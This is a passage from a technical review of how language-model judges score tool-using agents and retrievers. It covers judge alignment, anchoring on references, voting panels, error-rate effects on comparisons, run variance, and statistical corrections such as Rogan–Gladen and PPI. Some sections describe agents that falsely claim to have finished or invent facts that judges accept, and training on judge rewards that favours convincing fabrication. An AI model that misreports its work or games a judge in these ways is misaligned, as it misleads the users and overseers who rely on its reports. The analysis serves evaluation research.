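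The same few percentage points matter more for a weak retriever. When people judge instead of a language model, BM25's pass rate falls by a fifth in relative terms, while the larger HYSET's falls by less than 2%. These are net differences, in which wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out, so more verdicts may be wrong than the gaps suggest.

### Grading planned calls

Having people read runs is too slow for comparing many judges on many kinds of request. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) instead used a program as the standard for assessing judges. They generated 3,808 requests from business settings such as IT support and contract management. Each request comes with 8 to 19 tools and a reference sequence of two to five calls. Each request was also rewritten at three levels of difficulty, from explicit to vague. Five models, from SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote the calls.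 Six judges, also including GPT-5.4, graded the calls once with the reference sequence and once without it.

The judges in this benchmark grade planned calls that are not executed, so they don't have to interpret a tool's reply or work out whether a booking exists. The results bear on whether a judge can tell a sensible set of calls from a bad one, which is only part of judging a run.

A judge gives each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 on four points: the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and the coverage of the request. The program scores the same four points from 0 to 1 by comparing the plan with the reference. If the program gives *p* and the judge gives *ℓ*, the match on that point is

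1 − |*p* − *ℓ*|,

and the judge's alignment is the average match over the four points and all requests, as a percentage.

Alignment measures how closely a judge's scores match the program's, so a judge can lose alignment even when it is right. In one example, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 is unusual for them. The reference checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, and then combines the two results. Llama-3.3-70B swapped the first two calls, which makes no difference because neither depends on the other. The program, which compares the order position by position, scored it 0.33, while the judge, QwQ-32B, scored it 1. They agreed on the other three points, so the alignment is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.33)/4, or 83%, although most people would side with the judge on the order.

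The program also accepts some mistakes that a person would penalize. It checks the names of the arguments but not their values, so a flight search with the wrong year can get full marks. A judge that marks the search down for this mistake has lower alignment with the program.

Verma and colleagues report that, on hard requests without a reference, all six judges' scores fall between 77 and 82% for four of the five models that wrote the calls, regardless of the judge's size. For the fifth model, SmolLM3-3B, the scores fall between 69 and 73%. In their detailed results, however, the scores for Llama-3.3-70B are above the 77 to 82% range.

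| Model that wrote the calls | Six judges, no reference | Six judges, with reference | A judge that always gives full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0–73.3% | 73.4–77.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9–79.0% | 78.7–84.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1–81.7% | 78.1–84.7% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3–84.6% | 82.2–87.5% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4–81.2% | 77.6–81.4% | 72.9% |

The last column follows from the formula. If an imaginary judge always sets *ℓ* to 1 without reading anything, the match equals *p*, so its alignment equals the program's average score for those calls. The six judges did no better than this imaginary judge for Llama-3.3-70B, and beat it by less than two points for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B were the only models for which every judge beat it by more than three points.

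Verma and colleagues attribute the band mainly to the difficulty of the requests. Their prompt without a reference tells judges to give full marks by default. Changing that default to 0.5 raised alignment by at most one point for the three strongest models and by four to six points for the two weakest. For most of the models, the table suggests a simpler explanation, which is that judges without a reference give full marks so often that their alignment largely depends on how good the calls are.

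Some of the disagreement on hard requests may also come from errors in the reference. Three language models checked a sample of 198 rewritten requests, and for 23% of them at least one model flagged the original calls as possibly no longer fitting the hard version. The vaguer ToolBench requests in *Tool Retrieval Bridge* may have the same problem.

### When a reference makes a judge worse

Showing judges the correct calls as a reference helped QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but it lowered the average alignment of GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9. GPT-5.4's decline came from the easier requests. On hard requests, the reference raised its alignment for four of the five models.

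Most of the loss was in grading the order of the calls, where Gemini's agreement with the program fell from 80% to 64%. Verma and colleagues attribute this to strong judges penalising orders that differ from the reference but would work equally well. But the program penalises those orders too, so a judge that did the same would usually agree with it more.

Their own case studies suggest instead that Gemini gives too much credit. In one, a user asks about a cheese left at room temperature and wants to know its shelf life, among other things. The plan leaves out the call that predicts the shelf life. When Gemini had the reference, it described the order as logical and gave full marks. Without the reference, it gave 0.5, although for a different fault. In another case, Gemini identified that a call needed an input no earlier call had produced, but only when it had no reference.

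To test whether the reference's content matters, the researchers gave two judges the reference from a different request. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the calls.

| Judge | Difficulty | No reference | Right reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 95.7% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Medium | 92.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 84.6% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
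| QwQ-32B | Easy | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Medium | 92.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| QwQ-32B | Hard | 84.4% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

Gemini did no better with the right reference than with the wrong one, while QwQ seems to have ignored the wrong one. Verma and colleagues call Gemini's result pure anchoring, but a judge that compared the calls with an unrelated reference should have found almost all of them wrong. The mere presence of a reference seems to have changed how Gemini graded, perhaps because the prompt with a reference no longer encourages full marks by default. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because the paper's main results for hard requests with the right reference are higher, at 82.2% rather than 78.9% for Gemini and 87.5% rather than 84.6% for QwQ.

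### Settings that barely matter

Switching QwQ's step-by-step reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. Changing a judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, changed alignment by at most 0.6 points in two other tests. But these are averages over thousands of requests, so individual verdicts could still flip in both directions and cancel out, which would matter on a benchmark with only 95 tasks.

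The format of the prompt had a larger effect. Asking for a separate score on each of the four criteria, instead of a free-form assessment, raised one judge's alignment by 5 to 6.5 points. With another judge and weaker calls, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it slightly on hard ones.

Verma and colleagues also compared the program with people on 120 hard requests. The annotators accepted 445 of its 480 scores (93%). They saw those scores before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree, and only one person checked each request. The researchers then corrected the 35 disputed scores and measured the judges again. QwQ fell from first place to third, and GPT-OSS-120B moved to first. The paper reports that judges' alignment dropped by up to 10.2 points, but correcting 35 of 480 scores can lower it by at most 7.3, so this comparison is too unreliable to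 use for choosing a judge.

### What misleads a judge

In LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues sorted their judge's 40 errors on the Claude runs into four groups. The most common cause was a false report by the agent.

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The agent wrongly assumed that it had finished, or had information it lacked, and the judge went along | 18 |
| Judge and people disagreed on whether the output was complete | 12 |
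| They differed in how much detail or formatting they required | 7 |
| Other, mostly mistakes by the human annotators | 3 |

Errors in the first group are false passes by definition, and they make up 18 of the 26. The judge made these errors even though it could read the tool calls and, in principle, notice that a step was missing. Other judges may be harder to mislead. In the test from *Gecko*, the judge accepted one in eight failed runs with real replies, compared with 43% here.

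This kind of error is a particular problem when comparing retrievers, because a judge that accepts an invented exchange rate gives credit to a retriever that never found the currency tool. The worse the retriever, the more often the agent lacks a tool it needs, so false passes would tend to narrow the measured gap between bad and good retrievers. In Hong and colleagues' results, however, GPT-4 overrated BM25 by about as much as the trained retrievers. The small agent in that test may have failed too obviously to mislead the judge.

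A judge given only the final answer, as in MCP-Atlas, can't make this check. Bandi and colleagues attribute 4.1% of failures mainly to invented facts, but they diagnosed only failed runs, so they didn't count inventions in passing answers. Some of the 12 errors the audit's experts found may have come from the benchmark's 75% threshold rather than from a misreading by the judge, since they assessed whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted.

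Judges might also favour calls they wrote themselves. Verma and colleagues found no overall sign of this when GPT-5.4 graded its own calls. But its scores for the order of those calls were on average 0.17 higher than the program's, compared with less than 0.01 higher for any other model's calls. Verma and colleagues therefore could not rule out self-preference in scoring order.

### What a panel of judges can add

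Combining several judges would work well if they made different mistakes. If ten judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, at least six would be right on 85% of runs. Mo and colleagues had ten models vote on Claude Sonnet 4's runs, and the vote agreed with people 78% of the time. That is much better than the weakest judge (59%) but slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 alone (81%). They reasonably recommend voting when nobody knows which judge is good.

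They also report that on 98% of the runs, at least one of the ten judges agreed with people, and they give this as an upper limit for such a panel. This figure means little, because at least one of ten coin tosses would give the right verdict 99.9% of the time.

In AgentJudgeBench, a panel of six judges did no better than the best single judge. On hard requests without a reference, the panel reached 79.5% and the best single judge reached 79.8%. Without a reference, the judges gave identical scores 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.56 because nearly all of them gave full marks to nearly everything. With a reference, they agreed 79.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.42.

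Adding a judge that differs from the rest doesn't necessarily help either. Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade text, agreed with the other six at close to chance level, but its alignment was also 20 to 30 points lower. A panel needs judges that are both accurate and different from one another, and those seem hard to find among general-purpose models. However, Verma and colleagues cite GeoBenchX, a benchmark whose panel of three judges agreed with people on 88 to 96% of its geographic tasks.

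Having several judges vote does not give them evidence that they all lack. If every judge reads only the agent's report, all of them may accept a hotel booking that the agent never made.

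## From single verdicts to a comparison of systems

A developer comparing two retrievers cares more about the gap between their pass rates than about any single verdict. Wrong verdicts can shrink, widen or reverse that gap, depending on whether the check makes the same errors with both retrievers.

Let *θ* be the true pass rate, the share of runs that fulfil the request. The check wrongly rejects a share *a* of the good runs (its false-fail rate) and wrongly accepts a share *b* of the bad ones (its false-pass rate). The runs that pass are the good ones it accepts plus the bad ones it accepts:

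observed pass rate = *θ*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *θ*)*b*.

Suppose retriever A has a true pass rate of 60% and retriever B 66%, and the check has a false-fail rate of 10% and a false-pass rate of 20%. In the last row, the false-pass rate is 30% for A and still 20% for B.

| Retriever | True pass rate | Good runs accepted | Bad runs accepted | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 66% | 59.4% | 6.8% | 66.2% |
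| A | 60% | 54.0% | 8.0% | 62.0% |
| A, with 30% false passes | 60% | 54.0% | 12.0% | 66.0% |

When the error rates are the same for both systems, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *b*, a quantity called Youden's *J*. Here *J* is 0.7, so the gap of 6 points shrinks to 4.2. The better retriever stays ahead as long as *J* is positive. When the error rates differ between systems, the worse retriever can come out ahead. In the last row the gap almost disappears, and A would score higher if its false-pass rate rose above 30.5%.

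The LiveMCPBench judge doubled Claude Sonnet 4's lead over Claude Opus 4 because its error rates differed between the two models. It rejected 7% of Sonnet's good runs but 14% of Opus's, and accepted 46% of Sonnet's bad runs and 41% of Opus's. If the judge's average error rates had applied to both models, Sonnet's lead would have shrunk to 1.9 points instead of doubling. With 95 runs per model, the difference in error rates may be due to chance.

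### How a retriever can change the check's errors

A check's error rates depend on the runs it is applied to, and the retriever affects those runs. An agent that lacks a tool may invent a result that the judge accepts, while one that has every tool is more likely to fail visibly, for example with an error message from the booking service. The weaker retriever could then have the higher false-pass rate, as in the last row of the table.

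False fails from coded checks can make the weaker retriever score higher. If the checks reject B's substitute tools often enough to raise B's false-fail rate from 10% to 20%, its observed pass rate drops to 59.6%, below A's 62.0%.

Most measurements of such differences come from other tasks. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two small models' answers to the same exam questions. In biology, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics the values were closer, 0.52 and 0.40. A judge that works well for one system may therefore be nearly useless for another, even on the same questions.

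### Twenty-three runs of one benchmark

Pass rates also vary by chance, because agents and judges are partly random. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent, the same 95 tasks and the same scoring software. The pass rate averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks).

The spread of 18.9 points looks alarming, but chance alone could produce nearly as much on so few tasks. If every task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be

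√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) = 4.7 points,

and 23 runs would typically span about 18 points. Independent chance can't produce a larger deviation than this at the same average pass rate, because tasks that always pass or always fail add no variation. Real benchmarks contain many such tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, half of the 32 test cases gave the same result in all five runs of one agent. If half of the LiveMCPBench tasks were that stable, chance would explain at most 3.6 points.

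The rest would have to come from something that affects many tasks in the same run, such as an outage or a change in how a provider serves the model. But 23 runs are too few to be sure there is anything left to explain, since the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 4.2 to 7.6 points.

The size of the variation matters more to a developer than its source. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 5.4, or 7.6 points. If B's expected lead is 4.2 points, as in the example with equal errors, B would score lower than A in about 29% of single-run comparisons.

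### Separating the agent from the judge

The reruns can't show how much of the variation comes from the judge, because each one produced new trajectories, for which the scorer wrote new key points and gave new verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment that would separate the two sources. Researchers would score one set of trajectories many times, with fixed key points and with regenerated ones.

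The law of total variance turns such an experiment into numbers. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses it to separate evaluation noise from real differences between automatically improved agents. Applied to a benchmark run with trajectories *T*, it gives

Var(score) = E[Var(score | *T*)] + Var(E[score | *T*]).

The first term is the judge's variation when the trajectories stay the same, and the second is the variation between sets of trajectories.

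*The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies this design to a judge that operates web pages in a browser and scores them. In one case, the judge scored the same page and browser session five times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 8.5 around an average of 1,524. In another, the standard deviation was 11.4, and the paper identifies scoring as the main obstacle to reproducible results there.

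In other benchmarks, the agent seems to vary more than the judge. In *AgentLens*, 60.5% of the variance in the overall score came from formal checks of the final state, and much less came from the judge's ratings. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, attributes 40 to 80% of the variance in its judge-graded measures to differences between repeated trials. The judge could account for a larger share of the variance in LiveMCPBench, because the scorer generates new criteria each time.

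The split determines which kind of repetition is worth paying for. If the agent contributes a variance of *σ*ₐ² and the judge *σ*ⱼ², the average over *R* runs, each scored *M* times, has a variance of

*σ*ₐ²/*R* + *σ*ⱼ²/(*RM*).

Averaging over new runs reduces the variance from both the agent and the judge, while rescoring the same run reduces only the judge's. If the two contributed equal variance to the 5.4-point standard deviation, averaging four runs would lower it to 2.7 points, but averaging four scorings of one run would lower it only to 4.3.

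Even when code checks the results, scores still vary because the agent behaves differently from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-Bench Verified, where automated tests decide whether an agent has fixed a software bug. The same system's pass rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which should make a model's output nearly deterministic. Runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different solutions. The researchers warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

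### Using the same requests for both systems

Running both retrievers on the same requests removes a good deal of noise, because a request's difficulty affects both. Requests on which the two verdicts agree don't show which retriever is better, so McNemar's test uses only those on which they differ. If the retrievers were equally good, each of those requests would be equally likely to favour either one.

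Suppose that, on 600 requests, B alone passes 93 and A alone passes 57, so B leads by 6 points. The test statistic is

(93 − 57)² / (93 + 57) = 8.64,

and equally good retrievers would produce a gap at least this large about 0.3% of the time. On LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks, the same proportions would give about 15 against 9. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 24 coin tosses is 31%, so this result would be poor evidence that B is better.

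*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the mid-p version of the test for samples under 100. This version counts only half the probability of the exact result observed, which makes the test less conservative. In the small example, it lowers the *p*-value from 0.31 to 0.23.

Hong and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the smaller version of HYSET with the best competing retriever. For the difference in pass rate, the *p*-value was 0.0016 with GPT-4's verdicts and 0.015 with human ones. They ran eight tests and note that the human result would not be significant at the 1% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The corrected threshold would be 0.00125, so the GPT-4 result would not be significant either, by a narrow margin. HYSET's higher pass rate is probably real, but the evidence for it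 is weaker than for its higher completeness, where *p* was below 0.0001.

A paired test also gives a rough estimate of how many requests a comparison needs. Detecting a gap *g* with 80% probability at the usual 5% level takes about 7.84 × *d*/*g*² requests, where *d* is the share of requests on which the verdicts differ. With perfect verdicts, *d* = 0.25 and *g* = 0.06, about 540 requests are enough. The imperfect check in the example shrinks *g* to 0.042. If its errors on the two runs are independent, it also raises *d* to 0.35, because some of its mistakes look like differences between the retrievers. The comparison would need nearly 1,600 requests, far more than the 600 that Hong and colleagues used.

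The bootstrap is another way to measure uncertainty. A program draws requests at random from the benchmark, with replacement, until it has as many as the benchmark contains, then calculates the gap between the retrievers. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. Each draw must keep a request's verdicts for both retrievers together, along with any repeated runs. Five runs on 95 tasks give 475 verdicts, but treating them as 475 separate tasks would make the range too narrow.

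Related requests, such as several that ToolBench's generator wrote from the same few tools, should stay together for the same reason. Arawjo advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. In simulations of paired pass-or-fail data, all the types of bootstrap interval contained the true value less often than they should, even with 100 items.

None of these methods detects a biased check. If A's false-pass rate is 30%, a paired test on a very large benchmark would estimate the gap at 0.2 points with great precision, although the true gap is 6 points.

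### Passing every time

A user who relies on an agent every day may care more about consistency than about the average. The measure pass^*k* is the probability that *k* runs of the same request all succeed. If *c* of the *n* recorded runs on a request passed, the estimate is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

the share of all groups of *k* recorded runs in which every run passed. An agent that succeeds in three of four runs has an estimated pass^2 of 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark's score is the average over requests.

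Two retrievers with the same pass rate can differ widely in pass^4. With the first, the agent might have a 60% chance of passing each request, so its pass^4 would be 0.6⁴, or 13%. With the second, it might always pass 60% of the requests and never pass the rest, so its pass^4 would be 60%. Gupta cites τ-bench results in which agents that passed 60% of single runs succeeded consistently on only 25% of tasks.

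In Gupta's own small test, agents attempted each travel task twice. They passed 87.5% of the runs, but passed both runs on only 75% of the tasks. These figures imply that no travel task failed twice, so the failures came from inconsistent performance rather than from tasks beyond the agents' ability.

Verdict errors can distort pass^*k* more than an ordinary pass rate. If a check randomly rejects 10% of good runs, a perfect agent scores a 90% pass rate but a pass^4 of 66%. An error in the answer key does not compound this way, because it fails the same request every time. A low pass^*k* could therefore come from an unreliable agent or an unreliable judge. Rescoring the same trajectories would again show which.

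### Correcting the pass rate with human labels

If people label a sample of runs, researchers can estimate the check's errors and remove their average effect. The oldest method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing and solves the error formula for the true rate:

*θ* = (observed pass rate − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

In the example with equal errors, this turns 62.0% back into (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70, or 60%, and 66.2% into 66%. If an observed pass rate is below the false-pass rate, the formula gives a negative result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the method to count similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero.

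*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to language-model judges and derives an interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the pass rate. In one example, about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. That example is unusually favourable because the corrected pass rate is zero, so the interval can extend only upward.

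Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't estimate the two error rates separately. It measures how much the judge overstates the pass rate on the labelled runs and subtracts that from the judge's overall figure. A refinement called PPI++ also adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human pass rate on labelled runs + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs).

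The method chooses *λ* from the data, so a poor judge gets little weight, and none when *λ* = 0. The Rogan–Gladen estimator instead divides by *J*, which is small when the judge is poor, and this magnifies every error.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, with labels for 10% of the data. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals ruled out almost nothing.

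Suppose retriever A has 800 runs, and people label a random 200 of them. With the example's 10% false fails and 20% false passes, the variance formulas in these papers give the following 95% margins of error.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 points |

Here, correcting the judge's verdicts with Rogan–Gladen is worse than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on chatbot votes, even assuming unlimited data labeled by the judge. On an easier benchmark, one judge was accurate enough that correcting its verdicts worked better than using human labels alone.

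### Why comparisons need more labels

PPI can also estimate the gap between two retrievers directly. People label both runs for a sample of requests, and the correction is the average difference between the gap in the judge's scores and the gap in people's labels. Arawjo built and tested corrected versions of nine common statistical tests on this principle. The benefit depends on *ρ*², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if *ρ*² is at least 0.4, where adding the judge helps about as much as having 1.5 times as many human labels, and considers a judge with *ρ*² below 0.2 too poor to use.

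For a single pass rate, the judge in the example has a *ρ*² of 0.50. For the gap between A and B, *ρ*² is about 0.34 if the retrievers' true results differ on a quarter of the requests and the judge's errors are independent. It is lower because pairing removes the variation that both retrievers share, which the judge partly captures, but leaves the judge's errors on each run. The correction therefore reduces the labelling by at most a third. To detect the 6-point gap reliably, people would still have to label both runs for about 360 requests. At the 11 minutes per run of the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, that would take about 130 hours.

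The correction is still needed when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, uncorrected tests produced the most false differences when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range usually described as almost perfect. With pass-or-fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the number of false differences, but some remained.

Reusing one system's labels for another would save money, but each method needs a different assumption to do this. Suppose researchers label only A's runs and find that the judge overstates its pass rate by 2 points. They then test a much weaker retriever with a true pass rate of 30%, for which the judge reports 41%. PPI would subtract the same 2 points and give 39%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 30%, because it needs only the judge's two error rates to stay the same. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

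That advantage disappears if the retriever changes the error rates. If A's false-pass rate is 30% but the researchers assume 20%, Rogan–Gladen corrects A's observed 66.0% to 65.7%, and A still looks as good as B. Fiedler's exam data show how large this error can be. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
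|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of labels for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Rogan–Gladen with shared labels put the better model 33 points behind, with an interval from −49 to −19, which made a wrong result look certain. Separate labels avoided this false certainty, but the interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ put the better model ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true size, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each system and the difference between them, and weakening the conclusion when *J* is low or differs between systems. These warnings are sensible but don't catch every error. In mathematics, shared labels produced a false lead for Qwen even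 though the difference in *J* was small enough to be chance.

For retrievers, the safest design is to label a random sample of each system's runs and use PPI++. The sample must be random because labeling only the doubtful or convenient cases gives a misleading correction. Arawjo's software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, but 15 is only the minimum for the statistics to work and is far too few to distinguish retrievers that perform similarly. Any flaw in the annotators' rubric also affects the corrected figure.

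### When the verdict is also the reward

The errors matter more when developers train a retriever on the verdicts. HYSET's execution feedback works this way. If the agent's answer to a request *x* with the tool set *E* earns a reward *ρ* between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the correlation above), training reduces

−*ρ* log *P*(*E* | *x*),

where *P* is the probability that the retriever assigns to that set among the candidates. A run with a reward of 0 has no effect, while a false pass strengthens a bad tool set as much as a real success strengthens a good one.

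If the check's error rates are the same for every tool set, training still favours tool sets with higher true pass rates, because the average reward, *b* + *Jθ*, rises with the true pass rate. Unequal error rates can again reverse this preference. Suppose one tool set succeeds 50% of the time and has a 20% false-pass rate, while another succeeds 40% of the time but produces convincing made-up answers that pass 40% of the time. If both have a 10% false-fail rate, the first earns an average reward of 0.55 and the second 0.60, so training favours the worse set. If the same judge also runs the final test, the pass rate will appear to improve even though the true rate is lower.

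The human verdicts that Hong and colleagues collected show no clear sign of this problem, since GPT-4 didn't overrate HYSET more than it did the retrievers without such training. But HYSET also differs from those retrievers in its design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. To isolate it, people would have to judge the same retriever's runs before and after the training.

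Training on a judge is tempting because it avoids many hours of human review. Hong and colleagues allowed up to 20,000 runs for feedback and spent $186 on judge calls in training. At the audit's pace, people would need about 3,600 hours to review 20,000 runs.

Developers can also tune a system to the check without training on it. If they try ten equally good versions of a retriever on a benchmark as noisy as LiveMCPBench and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be about 8 points too high on average. Running the winner again corrects for luck, but its score will still be too high if it won because the judge marks its mistakes as correct.

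Human labels from before the training can't rule this out either, because the training may have changed which mistakes the agent makes and how often the judge accepts them. Detecting such a change requires new human labels on the trained system's runs, including some that the judge accepted.
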